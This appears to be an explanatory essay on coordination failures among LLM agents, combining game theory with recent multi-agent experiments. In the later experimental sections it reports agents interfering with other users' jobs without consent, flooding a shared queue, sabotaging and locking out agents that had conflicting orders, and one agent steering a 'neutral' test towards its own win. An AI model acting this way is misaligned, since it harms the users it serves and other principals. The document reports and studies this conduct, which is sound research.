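# Coordination failures among AI agents and the principles that might prevent them

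## What kinds of situation make agents need to coordinate?

A coordination failure is an outcome that every agent involved likes less than another they could have reached together. Philosophers have discussed such failures among people since at least David Hume. They now also matter for LLM agents, which are AI systems that use a large language model to take actions towards a goal, often on behalf of a user. These agents increasingly encounter agents that work for somebody else.

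Agents can need to coordinate even on a task as simple as ordering a group lunch. Suppose eight colleagues each ask their own assistant to add a meal to a shared order with a spending cap. Any of the assistants can fill a cart, but each meal uses up part of the cap, so eight assistants that each serve their own user well can together produce an order that exceeds the cap and can't be placed. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built group orders of this kind, along with settings such as a clinic's calendar and an overnight computing budget shared by several researchers. They chose requests that current models can handle one at a time. In all four of their settings, the users as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

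### How to read a payoff table

Game theorists call such a situation a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, the actions open to each player, and numbers (payoffs) that express how each player ranks the outcomes. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player, so each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. For an AI agent, the payoffs would normally represent how well its user does.

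Hi-Lo is about the smallest game that poses a coordination problem. Two agents each choose Hi or Lo without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other agent does. Here the best reply to Hi is Hi and the best reply to Lo is Lo. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Both agents choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Lo. Moving from both choosing Lo to both choosing Hi would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier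 is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Agents that both choose Lo can get stuck there, because neither gains by switching alone.

The hard part of Hi-Lo is deciding which of the two matches to aim for, even though people find the answer obvious and virtually all choose Hi in experiments. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory cannot derive that answer. An agent has a reason to choose Hi only if it expects the other agent to choose Hi, and the other agent is in the same position.

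Better information about the payoffs would not help two agents coordinate in Hi-Lo. The payoff table may already be common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This is more than both agents knowing the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Agents with common knowledge of the payoffs can still lack common knowledge of what they will do. The first should choose Hi only if it expects the second to choose Hi, which it can expect only if it thinks the second expects Hi from it, and so on. An announcement or a settled custom can end this regress, but agents that cannot talk and have never met have neither.

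### Four more games

In Hi-Lo, a mismatch hurts both agents equally, but in the Stag Hunt it hurts one more than the other. In the Stag Hunt story, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can go after a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best outcome for both agents is to hunt stag together. This is also an equilibrium, because an agent sure that its partner will hunt stag gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by hunting hare. But an agent that hunts stag gets 0 if its partner hunts hare, whereas hunting hare brings at least 2 whatever the partner does. Theorists call the stag outcome payoff-dominant (best for everyone) and the hare outcome risk-dominant (safer when each is unsure of the other). An agent that is neither greedy nor confused can still end up hunting hare if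 it has enough doubt about its partner, or about its partner's doubts.

The next game is called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. The payoffs are the ones Akata, Schulz and colleagues used to test language models in *Playing repeated games with large language models*.

| Battle of the Sexes | Football | Ballet |
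|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matches are equilibria and both lie on the Pareto frontier, so the advice to do what is better for everyone doesn't determine which one to choose. The agents still have to settle who gets the 10. If they randomise, in the equilibrium where each picks its own favourite with probability 10/17, they match only about 48% of the time and average about 4.1 each, well below the 7 that the less favoured agent gets in either match. Akata and colleagues note that people who play the game many times often take turns, but agents that meet only once can't do this.

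Sometimes agents do well only if they make different choices from each other. For example, two agents might each have to send a job to one of two servers, each of which can handle only one job.

| Divergence game | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Server B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mathematically, this is a matching game with one agent's options renamed, but the renaming matters a good deal in practice. Any reason one agent has for picking server A is also available to the other, and if both act on it, both get 0. If each tosses a coin instead, they at least choose different servers half of the time. The experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tests people and language models on the two tasks separately, rewarding the same answer in one setting and different answers in the other.

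In each game so far, an agent that expects its partner to play its part in a good outcome has every reason to play its own part too. This isn't true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized the payoffs usually used for it.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would do better if both cooperated. Trust does not help, because an agent gains most from defecting when it is certain its partner will cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives a low-stakes example of this kind of temptation.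 An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later, and cancel the rest. This is convenient for any one user, but if every assistant did it, nobody could find a table.

### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and plain incompetence

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. They define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly differ, which includes wars, lawsuits, an exhausted fishery and a group's failure to agree on a lunch order. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when firms' pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

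In the strict sense, agents have a common goal only if they rank all the outcomes the same way, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two agents that each want a prize for themselves have symmetrical goals, not a common one. By that standard Hi-Lo and the divergence game are games of common interest, but the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not. The Stag Hunt is harder to classify. Its best outcome is the same for both agents, but a lone hare hunter gets 3 while its partner gets 0, so they rank the other outcomes differently. Gold and Colman use a looser definition that includes the Stag Hunt, on which a game is one of common interest if a single outcome is better for everybody than all the others. The looser definition seems more useful for working out what would help agents coordinate, because the hunters already agree on what to aim for but lack confidence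 in each other.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) show in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that agents can come into conflict even when their goals are nearly the same. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its half, and the service is only as good as the weaker half. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own level is the lower one, or plus 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Its partner then does better by going to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0, the game's only equilibrium, where each gets 2. Yet no payoff differs from the quality of the service by more than 4, and with more quality levels to choose from, the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to just wanting a good service.

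Agents can also fail because they are bad at the task or easy to trick, and Hammond and colleagues treat this separately from the other three kinds of failure. One of their experiments distinguishes it fairly well from a failure to coordinate, though the results may look alike from outside. They gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, extra training in how to make way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned a US rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Models without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although either rule would have worked if both drivers had followed it.

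Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents will also be better at pursuing interests that go against the common good.

### What is different about AI agents as players

Game theory developed around people, firms and states. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that AI agents differ from these in ways that change the analysis. Software is routinely copied, so different people may run copies or near-copies of one agent, and an agent may in effect play against itself, a situation most humans never face. One reason to expect this to be common is that training a leading system is very expensive, and developers can spread the cost over millions of instances. Agents that are not copies may still share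 a base model, the general model that developers adapt into many products. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this could help them reason about one another.

Whether similarity helps agents coordinate depends on the game's payoffs. Two exact copies that apply the same fixed rule to the same description of Hi-Lo will always match, though possibly on Lo. In the divergence game, where they need to choose differently, the same two copies will always choose the same option. Other agents may also be able to read an AI agent's code and base their choices on how it decides.

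An economist who wants to predict behaviour may be content to list a game's equilibria, but a developer of AI agents has to get them to play the same equilibrium, preferably a good one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how this can fail when each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium that is slightly better for itself. The resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, if each agent chooses its own favourite option, both get a payoff of 0.

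### What a shared principle would have to do

One response is to give agents a shared principle, meaning a general rule for choosing that they all follow across many games and partners. There are three tests for such a rule.

A principle for coordination has to determine an agent's choice in each game. The rule "Do your part in the outcome with the highest total payoff" yields Hi, stag and cooperate. But it doesn't settle what to do in the Battle of the Sexes, where both matches total 17, or in the divergence game, where both ways of splitting up total 2.

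A coordination principle has to work with unfamiliar partners. The two driving models had rules for every scene they met, but those rules didn't help once the models shared a road. Agents from different developers will often meet without joint training or past dealings, and sometimes without time to talk. A principle that requires every agent to have already learned the same arbitrary custom only moves the coordination problem earlier, to the choice of custom.

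The principle must also not be ruinous to follow when others do not share it. A stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0, when hunting hare would have brought 2. A cooperator paired with a defector gets 0 instead of 1, while its partner gets 5. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, points to developers' clear financial incentives to build agents that resist exploitation as well as being friendly and helpful. A principle that left its followers open to exploitation would probably not stay shared for long.

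## Why can agents with the same goal still miss the best outcome?

The two agents in Hi-Lo always get the same payoff, so neither can exploit the other and both want the same outcome. Even so, it is hard to prove that a rational agent should choose Hi.

### The circle in Hi-Lo

Common knowledge of the payoffs gives neither agent a reason to expect Hi from the other. Adding common knowledge that both are rational, meaning that each makes the best reply to what it expects the other to do, doesn't solve the problem. The first agent then knows that the second will choose Hi if it expects Hi from the first. But the second will expect that only if it thinks the first has a reason to choose Hi, and whether the first has such a reason is still unsettled. Further levels of knowledge, such as the second knowing that the first knows the second is rational, leave the same question open.

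Common knowledge of rationality rules out some outcomes. Gold and Colman retell an argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that if a game has a single rational solution, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, an agent that worked out the solution would see that it could do better by choosing differently. But both agents choosing Lo is also a Nash equilibrium. If each expects the other to choose Lo, both are right and neither makes a mistake by choosing it, yet they get half of what they could have had.

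Gold and Colman argue that an agent with no idea what its partner will do can't justify choosing Hi by treating the partner's two choices as equally likely. On that assumption, Hi is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 on average and Lo only ½, so the agent should choose Hi. But if this argument is sound, a rational partner can work through it too and will choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The argument therefore works only if the partner doesn't reason.

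Assuming that a partner is equally likely to choose either option happens to give the right answer in Hi-Lo, because Hi is also the best reply to a partner that is certain to choose Hi. In the Stag Hunt, the same assumption makes stag worth 2 on average and hare 2.5, so two agents that both reason this way hunt hare, which is the worse equilibrium.

### Two people with the same cause

Agents can miss the best outcome even when none of them is pursuing its own payoff. Regan (1980) gives an example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Whiff and Poof each have a button, neither can influence the other's choice, and both want only to make the world as good as possible. Each cell below holds a single number, the total value of the result.

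| Regan's case | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Regan uses the case against act-utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Suppose neither man pushes. Given that Poof doesn't push, Whiff would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, so he was right not to push. The same goes for Poof. Yet together they have produced 4 units less than if both had pushed, in which case both would also have acted rightly. Act-utilitarianism is therefore compatible with the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

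Regan agrees with the many readers who will feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously push, but he points out that this doesn't follow from act-utilitarianism, which they satisfy equally well when neither pushes. They also can't rely on the argument that, because their positions are the same, they must act alike and so should pick the better of the two outcomes in which they do. In Regan's counterexample, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so acting alike gets them at most 3.

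He also gives an example of why agents shouldn't assume the other person is equally likely to push or not. The total is still 10 if both push and 6 if neither does, but it is 5 if only Whiff pushes and 0 if only Poof does. Under that assumption, Whiff expects an average of 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They end up with 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

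Regan claims that an agreement may still not help, even when agents can easily make one. Suppose Whiff and Poof both promise to push. Each should keep his promise if the other does, and break it if the other does not, so both can break the agreement and still satisfy act-utilitarianism. The natural objection is that a promise changes what each expects of the other. Regan answers that this assumes each will treat the other's words as a sign of what he will do, which act-utilitarianism does not ensure.

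Regan asks what would in fact be best given the other's choice, whatever the two men believe, so he isn't predicting how sensible people would behave. His argument shows that good motives and faultless individual choices are not enough to guarantee the best outcome. His remedy is for each agent to find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do its part in the best plan for that group. Hayward similarly argues in *Doing Our "Best"?* that altruists who follow individual reasons often do worse than those who follow the reasons they have as a team.

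### How sure an agent has to be

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to build a general theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose. One of their proposals was an axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever a game has one. This yields Hi in Hi-Lo, but only by assuming it, and Gold and Colman note that Harsanyi and Selten themselves saw the axiom as a stopgap.

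Risk dominance compares what an agent loses by leaving each equilibrium while the other agent stays. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that leaves the stag equilibrium drops from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. An agent that leaves the hare equilibrium drops from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses. That product is 1 for stag and 4 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

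If an agent believes its partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 2/3, so an agent that is 60% sure its partner will hunt stag should hunt hare. In Hi-Lo the corresponding threshold is only 1/3, so Hi is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the hunters might achieve nothing by telling each other they will hunt stag. In this Stag Hunt, even an agent that hunts hare does better if its partner hunts stag, getting 3 instead of 2. A hare hunter therefore has as much reason to promise stag as a stag hunter does, so the promise carries no information. According to Gold and Colman, this argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance axiom.

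People seem to do better than this when they can talk. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, describes a Stag Hunt that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1992. Coordination failure was widespread when the players could not communicate, still significant when only one of them could send a message, and absent when both could. This result counts against Regan's doubts about agreements, at least for humans, but it counts less against Aumann, because a hare hunter in that experiment got 800 points whatever the partner did and so had nothing to gain by lying.

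### Larger groups and the weakest link

The confidence that agents need in each other rises quickly with their number. Imagine ten hunters who each get 20 if all ten choose stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 12 regardless, and one who chooses stag gets nothing if anyone else chooses hare. A hunter should choose stag only if the chance that all nine others will do so is above 12/20, or 60%. A single companion would only have to be more than 60% reliable, but nine who decide independently each have to be about 94.5% reliable, since 0.945 multiplied by itself nine times is about 0.6. If each is 90% reliable, all nine choose stag only 39% of the time, and a hunter who chooses stag gets less than 8 on average.

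This calculation assumes that the hunters decide independently, which copies of one program may not do. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten identical LLM agents did reach the good equilibrium of a Stag Hunt that required unanimity.

Human groups have found it much harder. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a game in which the lowest effort anyone chose held back the whole group. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) gives each player's payoff as 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's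 own effort. The table shows the payoffs for three of the seven effort levels.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if all players choose 7. But whenever all choose the same level, no one gains by moving alone, so the game has seven equilibria, each better for everyone than the one below it. Suppose a group of 16 is at level 4 and one player is considering moving to 5. She gains 10 cents if all the others move up too and loses 10 cents if even one stays behind. She can therefore expect to gain only if the chance that all fifteen others move is above 50%, so each must be more than 95% likely to move.

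The groups quickly slid to the worst of the seven equilibria and stayed there for the rest of the ten rounds. In four of the six sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, and the players soon converged on the best outcome. When the cost was restored, they returned to the worst equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann report that pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome, whereas people who got a new partner each round did not. Several other teams have reproduced the slide, with groups as small as six.

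Crawford compares the game to a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to sit waiting, so each person aims to arrive just when the last one does. He attributes the slide in effort to people starting out unsure of each other and choosing a range of efforts. The lowest of fifteen or so choices is likely to be well below the average, and the players adjust towards it. After a few rounds they can predict each other well, but by then the group is at the lowest effort, where no one has a reason to change.

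Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failures like these are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Later experimenters got better results by making the best equilibrium pay more, lowering the cost of effort, or giving people more rounds to experiment. Based on the thresholds above, the first two changes should help because they lower the confidence a player needs before high effort is worth the risk. But failure is still a considerable risk when a large group depends on its least committed member, effort is expensive and the members can't talk.

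### When everybody knows, but not in common

The players in these experiments knew which game they were in. Agents can also fail when each knows that conditions favour acting together but this isn't common knowledge. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes its general form, and some made-up numbers will show how it works.

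Ann and Ben can each launch a joint project or play safe. A player who plays safe always gets 12. A player who launches gets 20 if the other also launches and conditions are good, and nothing otherwise. Conditions are usually bad, and only Ann can see them. When they are good, her computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Ann and Ben then each see how many messages their own computer sent, and choose whether to launch.

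If Ben receives nothing, conditions are probably bad, so he plays safe. Suppose Ann's computer sent one message and got no confirmation. Either her message was lost, which had a 1% chance of happening, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation was lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Ben is playing safe. Ann can therefore be at most 49.7% confident that he will launch, and she needs 60%, so she plays safe as well. Suppose instead that Ben received her message but heard nothing after confirming it. By the same calculation, his confirmation probably never reached her. She would then play safe, so he does too. The same argument applies after every further message. Even if the computers exchanged a thousand messages, Ann and Ben would both play safe, although both know that conditions are good.

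Ann and Ben would do better with fewer messages. If Ann's computer sent a single e-mail and neither of them expected a confirmation, she could be 99% sure that Ben had received it, and he would know that she had sent it. Both could then launch and would fail only one time in a hundred. In the longer exchange, Ann loses confidence because she waits for a confirmation that doesn't come.

Agents therefore don't need perfect common knowledge to coordinate. Krafft and colleagues use a graded version called common p-belief. Two agents have it when each believes the fact with probability at least p, each believes with probability at least p that the other does, and so on. Ann and Ben need p to be at least 0.6 to coordinate in their game. The single e-mail gives them 0.99, while the long exchange never gets them above about 0.5.

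Real people might not notice any of this. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested 802 people on a more everyday problem. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. Each chooses the canteen or the office without talking to the other. Meeting in the canteen is best, both going to the office is nearly as good, and splitting up is much worse than either.

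Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and would then go to the office. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and every earlier time. Whatever cut-off the two adopt, they will split up whenever one arrives before it and the other after. They can avoid this risk only by going to the office every day.

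The 680 participants, recruited online, each began with a $10 bonus and lost part of it in every round. Two players who always chose the office and said they were fully confident would each have kept $9.80 after ten rounds, but the average player kept $2.36. Most players went to the canteen if they arrived by 8:40, while those who arrived at 8:50 were divided. When one player arrived at 8:40 and the other at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. Players learned little from the penalties: when asked afterwards what time would be safe if they could agree on one beforehand, fewer than 4% answered that there was no such time. 89% thought that someone who arrived at 8:10 had common knowledge with their colleague that both were in time, though some may have understood the phrase in its everyday sense.

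Earnings were low partly because the penalties were harsh. A single split could cost as much as $9.21, whereas both going to the office cost as little as two cents. Bolander and colleagues show that under other payoffs, the best strategy can be to go to the canteen whenever one arrives before nine and accept that this will sometimes go wrong.

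## Do today's AI agents fail in these ways?

AI agents do miss outcomes that would be better for everyone they serve, and recent experiments give some idea of why. In some cases the agents' interests conflict. In others their goals are compatible, but they have wrong beliefs about each other or lack information that another agent holds. They may also be bad at the task. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a principle that helps agents pick the same equilibrium won't help an agent that can't manage a calendar.

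### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara and colleagues have a good way of separating skill from the other causes. They give the same task to a team, in which each user has their own agent, and to a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. If the coordinator succeeds where a team running on the same model fails, the model's lack of skill at the task can't fully explain the team's failure. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models, usually 20 times for each scenario and arrangement, and plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

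In the compute-budget setting, between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs that start automatically in the evening and share one budget. In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. If no agent stops anything, the jobs use up the budget in a little over five hours, though they need about fifteen to finish. One user needs her results for an executive review on Monday, and another says Friday would be fine. Anyone who reads all four requests can see whose jobs to stop, but each agent on a team starts with only its own user's request.

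Teams of Claude Opus 5 that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the coordinator. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12% in teams with messages and 32% with the coordinator. Without messages, the Opus teams achieved 7% and the Sonnet teams 2%. The situation is like a Battle of the Sexes with more players, because the group does far better if somebody gives way, but each user would rather somebody else did.

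Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents mostly didn't fight over the shared budget. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent. The GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max did interfere with other users' jobs, about four to seven times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. These results suggest that the teams' main problem was that nobody took charge of the budget. Limited skill also explains part of the shortfall, since even the Opus 5 coordinator missed a third of the possible value.

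Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on team size. Led teams with an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. This doesn't show that a led team is better than a single agent, because their instructions differed. The lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone."

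A second setting shows that a lead is neither necessary nor sufficient for good coordination. Four users each want a code change merged before a release deadline, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all four. In the tightest scenario, the Opus 5 team delivered 65% of the best possible value, while its coordinator delivered 79%. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the team's result to 38%. When the experimenters told every agent the release manager's order of priority, the team reached 97% with no lead.

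They also tried a written charter, which is closer to a shared principle. It asked the agents to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing. The charter raised the Opus 5 team to 81%, and adding a definition of value as the harm to the user if a change missed the deadline raised it to 100%. But Sonnet 5 teams started at 55% and reached only 58% with the charter and 59% with the definition. A principle that requires judgement apparently works only as well as the model's judgement, although some of these results rest on about five runs each.

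### Missing facts and unread messages

In the clinic setting, the calendar is full, and an urgent patient can get a same-day slot only if an agent moves a routine appointment. An urgent patient counts as a success if the agents book them in time and find the displaced patient a new slot. Each of the 17 to 52 callers has their own agent. In half of the scenarios, a patient gives all the relevant facts in one call ("assembled"), and in the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls ("scattered").

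| Success rate | Team, assembled | Coordinator, assembled | Team, scattered | Coordinator, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

The clinic is close to a game of common interest like Hi-Lo, because moving a routine appointment does little harm and everybody should agree on the aim. The two GPT models' teams did nearly as well as their coordinators when the facts arrived together and much worse when they were scattered, so their main problem was information. That doesn't explain the results for Opus 5, whose teams trailed their coordinators by about the same amount in both conditions. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least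 one agent had all the facts by the end. The Opus 5 agents tended to book urgent patients for a later day instead of moving another patient's appointment.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the teams three instructions: book urgent patients for the same day, act on information even when it comes from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than the coordinators, though the coordinators might also have improved with the same instructions. Much of the apparent coordination failure was therefore due to poor booking practices.

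Failures in the group-order setting from the first section have a more mundane cause, which is that the agent placing the order often hadn't seen the relevant message. In this setting, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an even share. Granting the request doesn't hurt anyone else, so this setting is also close to common interest, yet coordinators granted such requests about twice as often as teams did. In at least 94% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But only 47% to 67% were placed after the message had entered that agent's context, meaning the text it works from.

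Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, 46% succeeded when rerun unchanged, and 73% succeeded when agents were blocked from checking out with unread messages. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, with 47% succeeding. A lead can settle whose needs come first, but this doesn't help if the lead doesn't read its messages either.

Agents can talk to each other and still fail to pool what they know. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each of the decisive facts for the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other Claude models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts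 was right nearly every time. The agents had a common goal and enough skill, so the failure was one of belief. They either kept their private facts to themselves or didn't press them once the group seemed to agree.

### Swarms, queues and incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested much larger groups, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build an online fantasy game together, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. As the swarms grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for the oldest models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked in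 the same files as each other and still merged most of their changes.

One can read this as a Stag Hunt. Work on shared files succeeds only if the other agents keep their changes compatible, whereas an agent that keeps to its own files gets something done whatever the others do. On this reading, the oldest models tried to work on shared files without the skill for it, and the next generation kept to their own. All the finished games were bad, though, so coordination wasn't the only thing lacking. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive made little difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes even pairs of coding models doing worse than one model alone.

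Another of Anthropic's experiments resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each could improve its own chances by asking more often, so they wrote programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The immediate cause was a conflict of interest, although the agents also failed to foresee that the others would also make frequent requests. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

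The clearest conflict came from incompatible orders. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. All the models tested quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. This is roughly a three-player Battle of the Sexes, since each agent wanted its own language but an endless fight could leave them without a working program in any language. The agents' interests did conflict, but they made things worse by mistaking colleagues with different instructions for attackers.

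The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while in most of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs, one agent won by force or the conflict was still going on at the end. Agents typically made peace after working out that the others had conflicting orders, then cleaned up and asked a human to intervene. However, Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. In several runs they agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best, and the agent working in Rust tried to pick a test that looked neutral but it would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

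### What models do in the textbook games

The realistic settings mix several problems, which the simple games in the first section separate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs as above. Average cooperation rates across ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, though only four of the ten games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

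Most of the games lasted ten rounds, so constant defection can be a failure even for a selfish agent. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. One that always cooperates gets 30, and one that defects only in the last round gets 32. GPT-5 Nano defected 98% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so against such a partner its own score suffered too. It failed to account for how the partner would respond. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the best selfish strategy, cooperating in 54% of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

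The frontier models in this study played only against fixed strategies, once each, and never against each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and under 5% after a partner defected, so its average depends a good deal on which strategies it played against.

Models differed much less in the coordination games, with coordination rates between 62% and 85%. But Affonso counts any match as coordination, so two agents that both hunt hare score as well as two that both hunt stag. The average also includes a game in which one player wins by not matching. It therefore doesn't measure how often models reach the better equilibrium.

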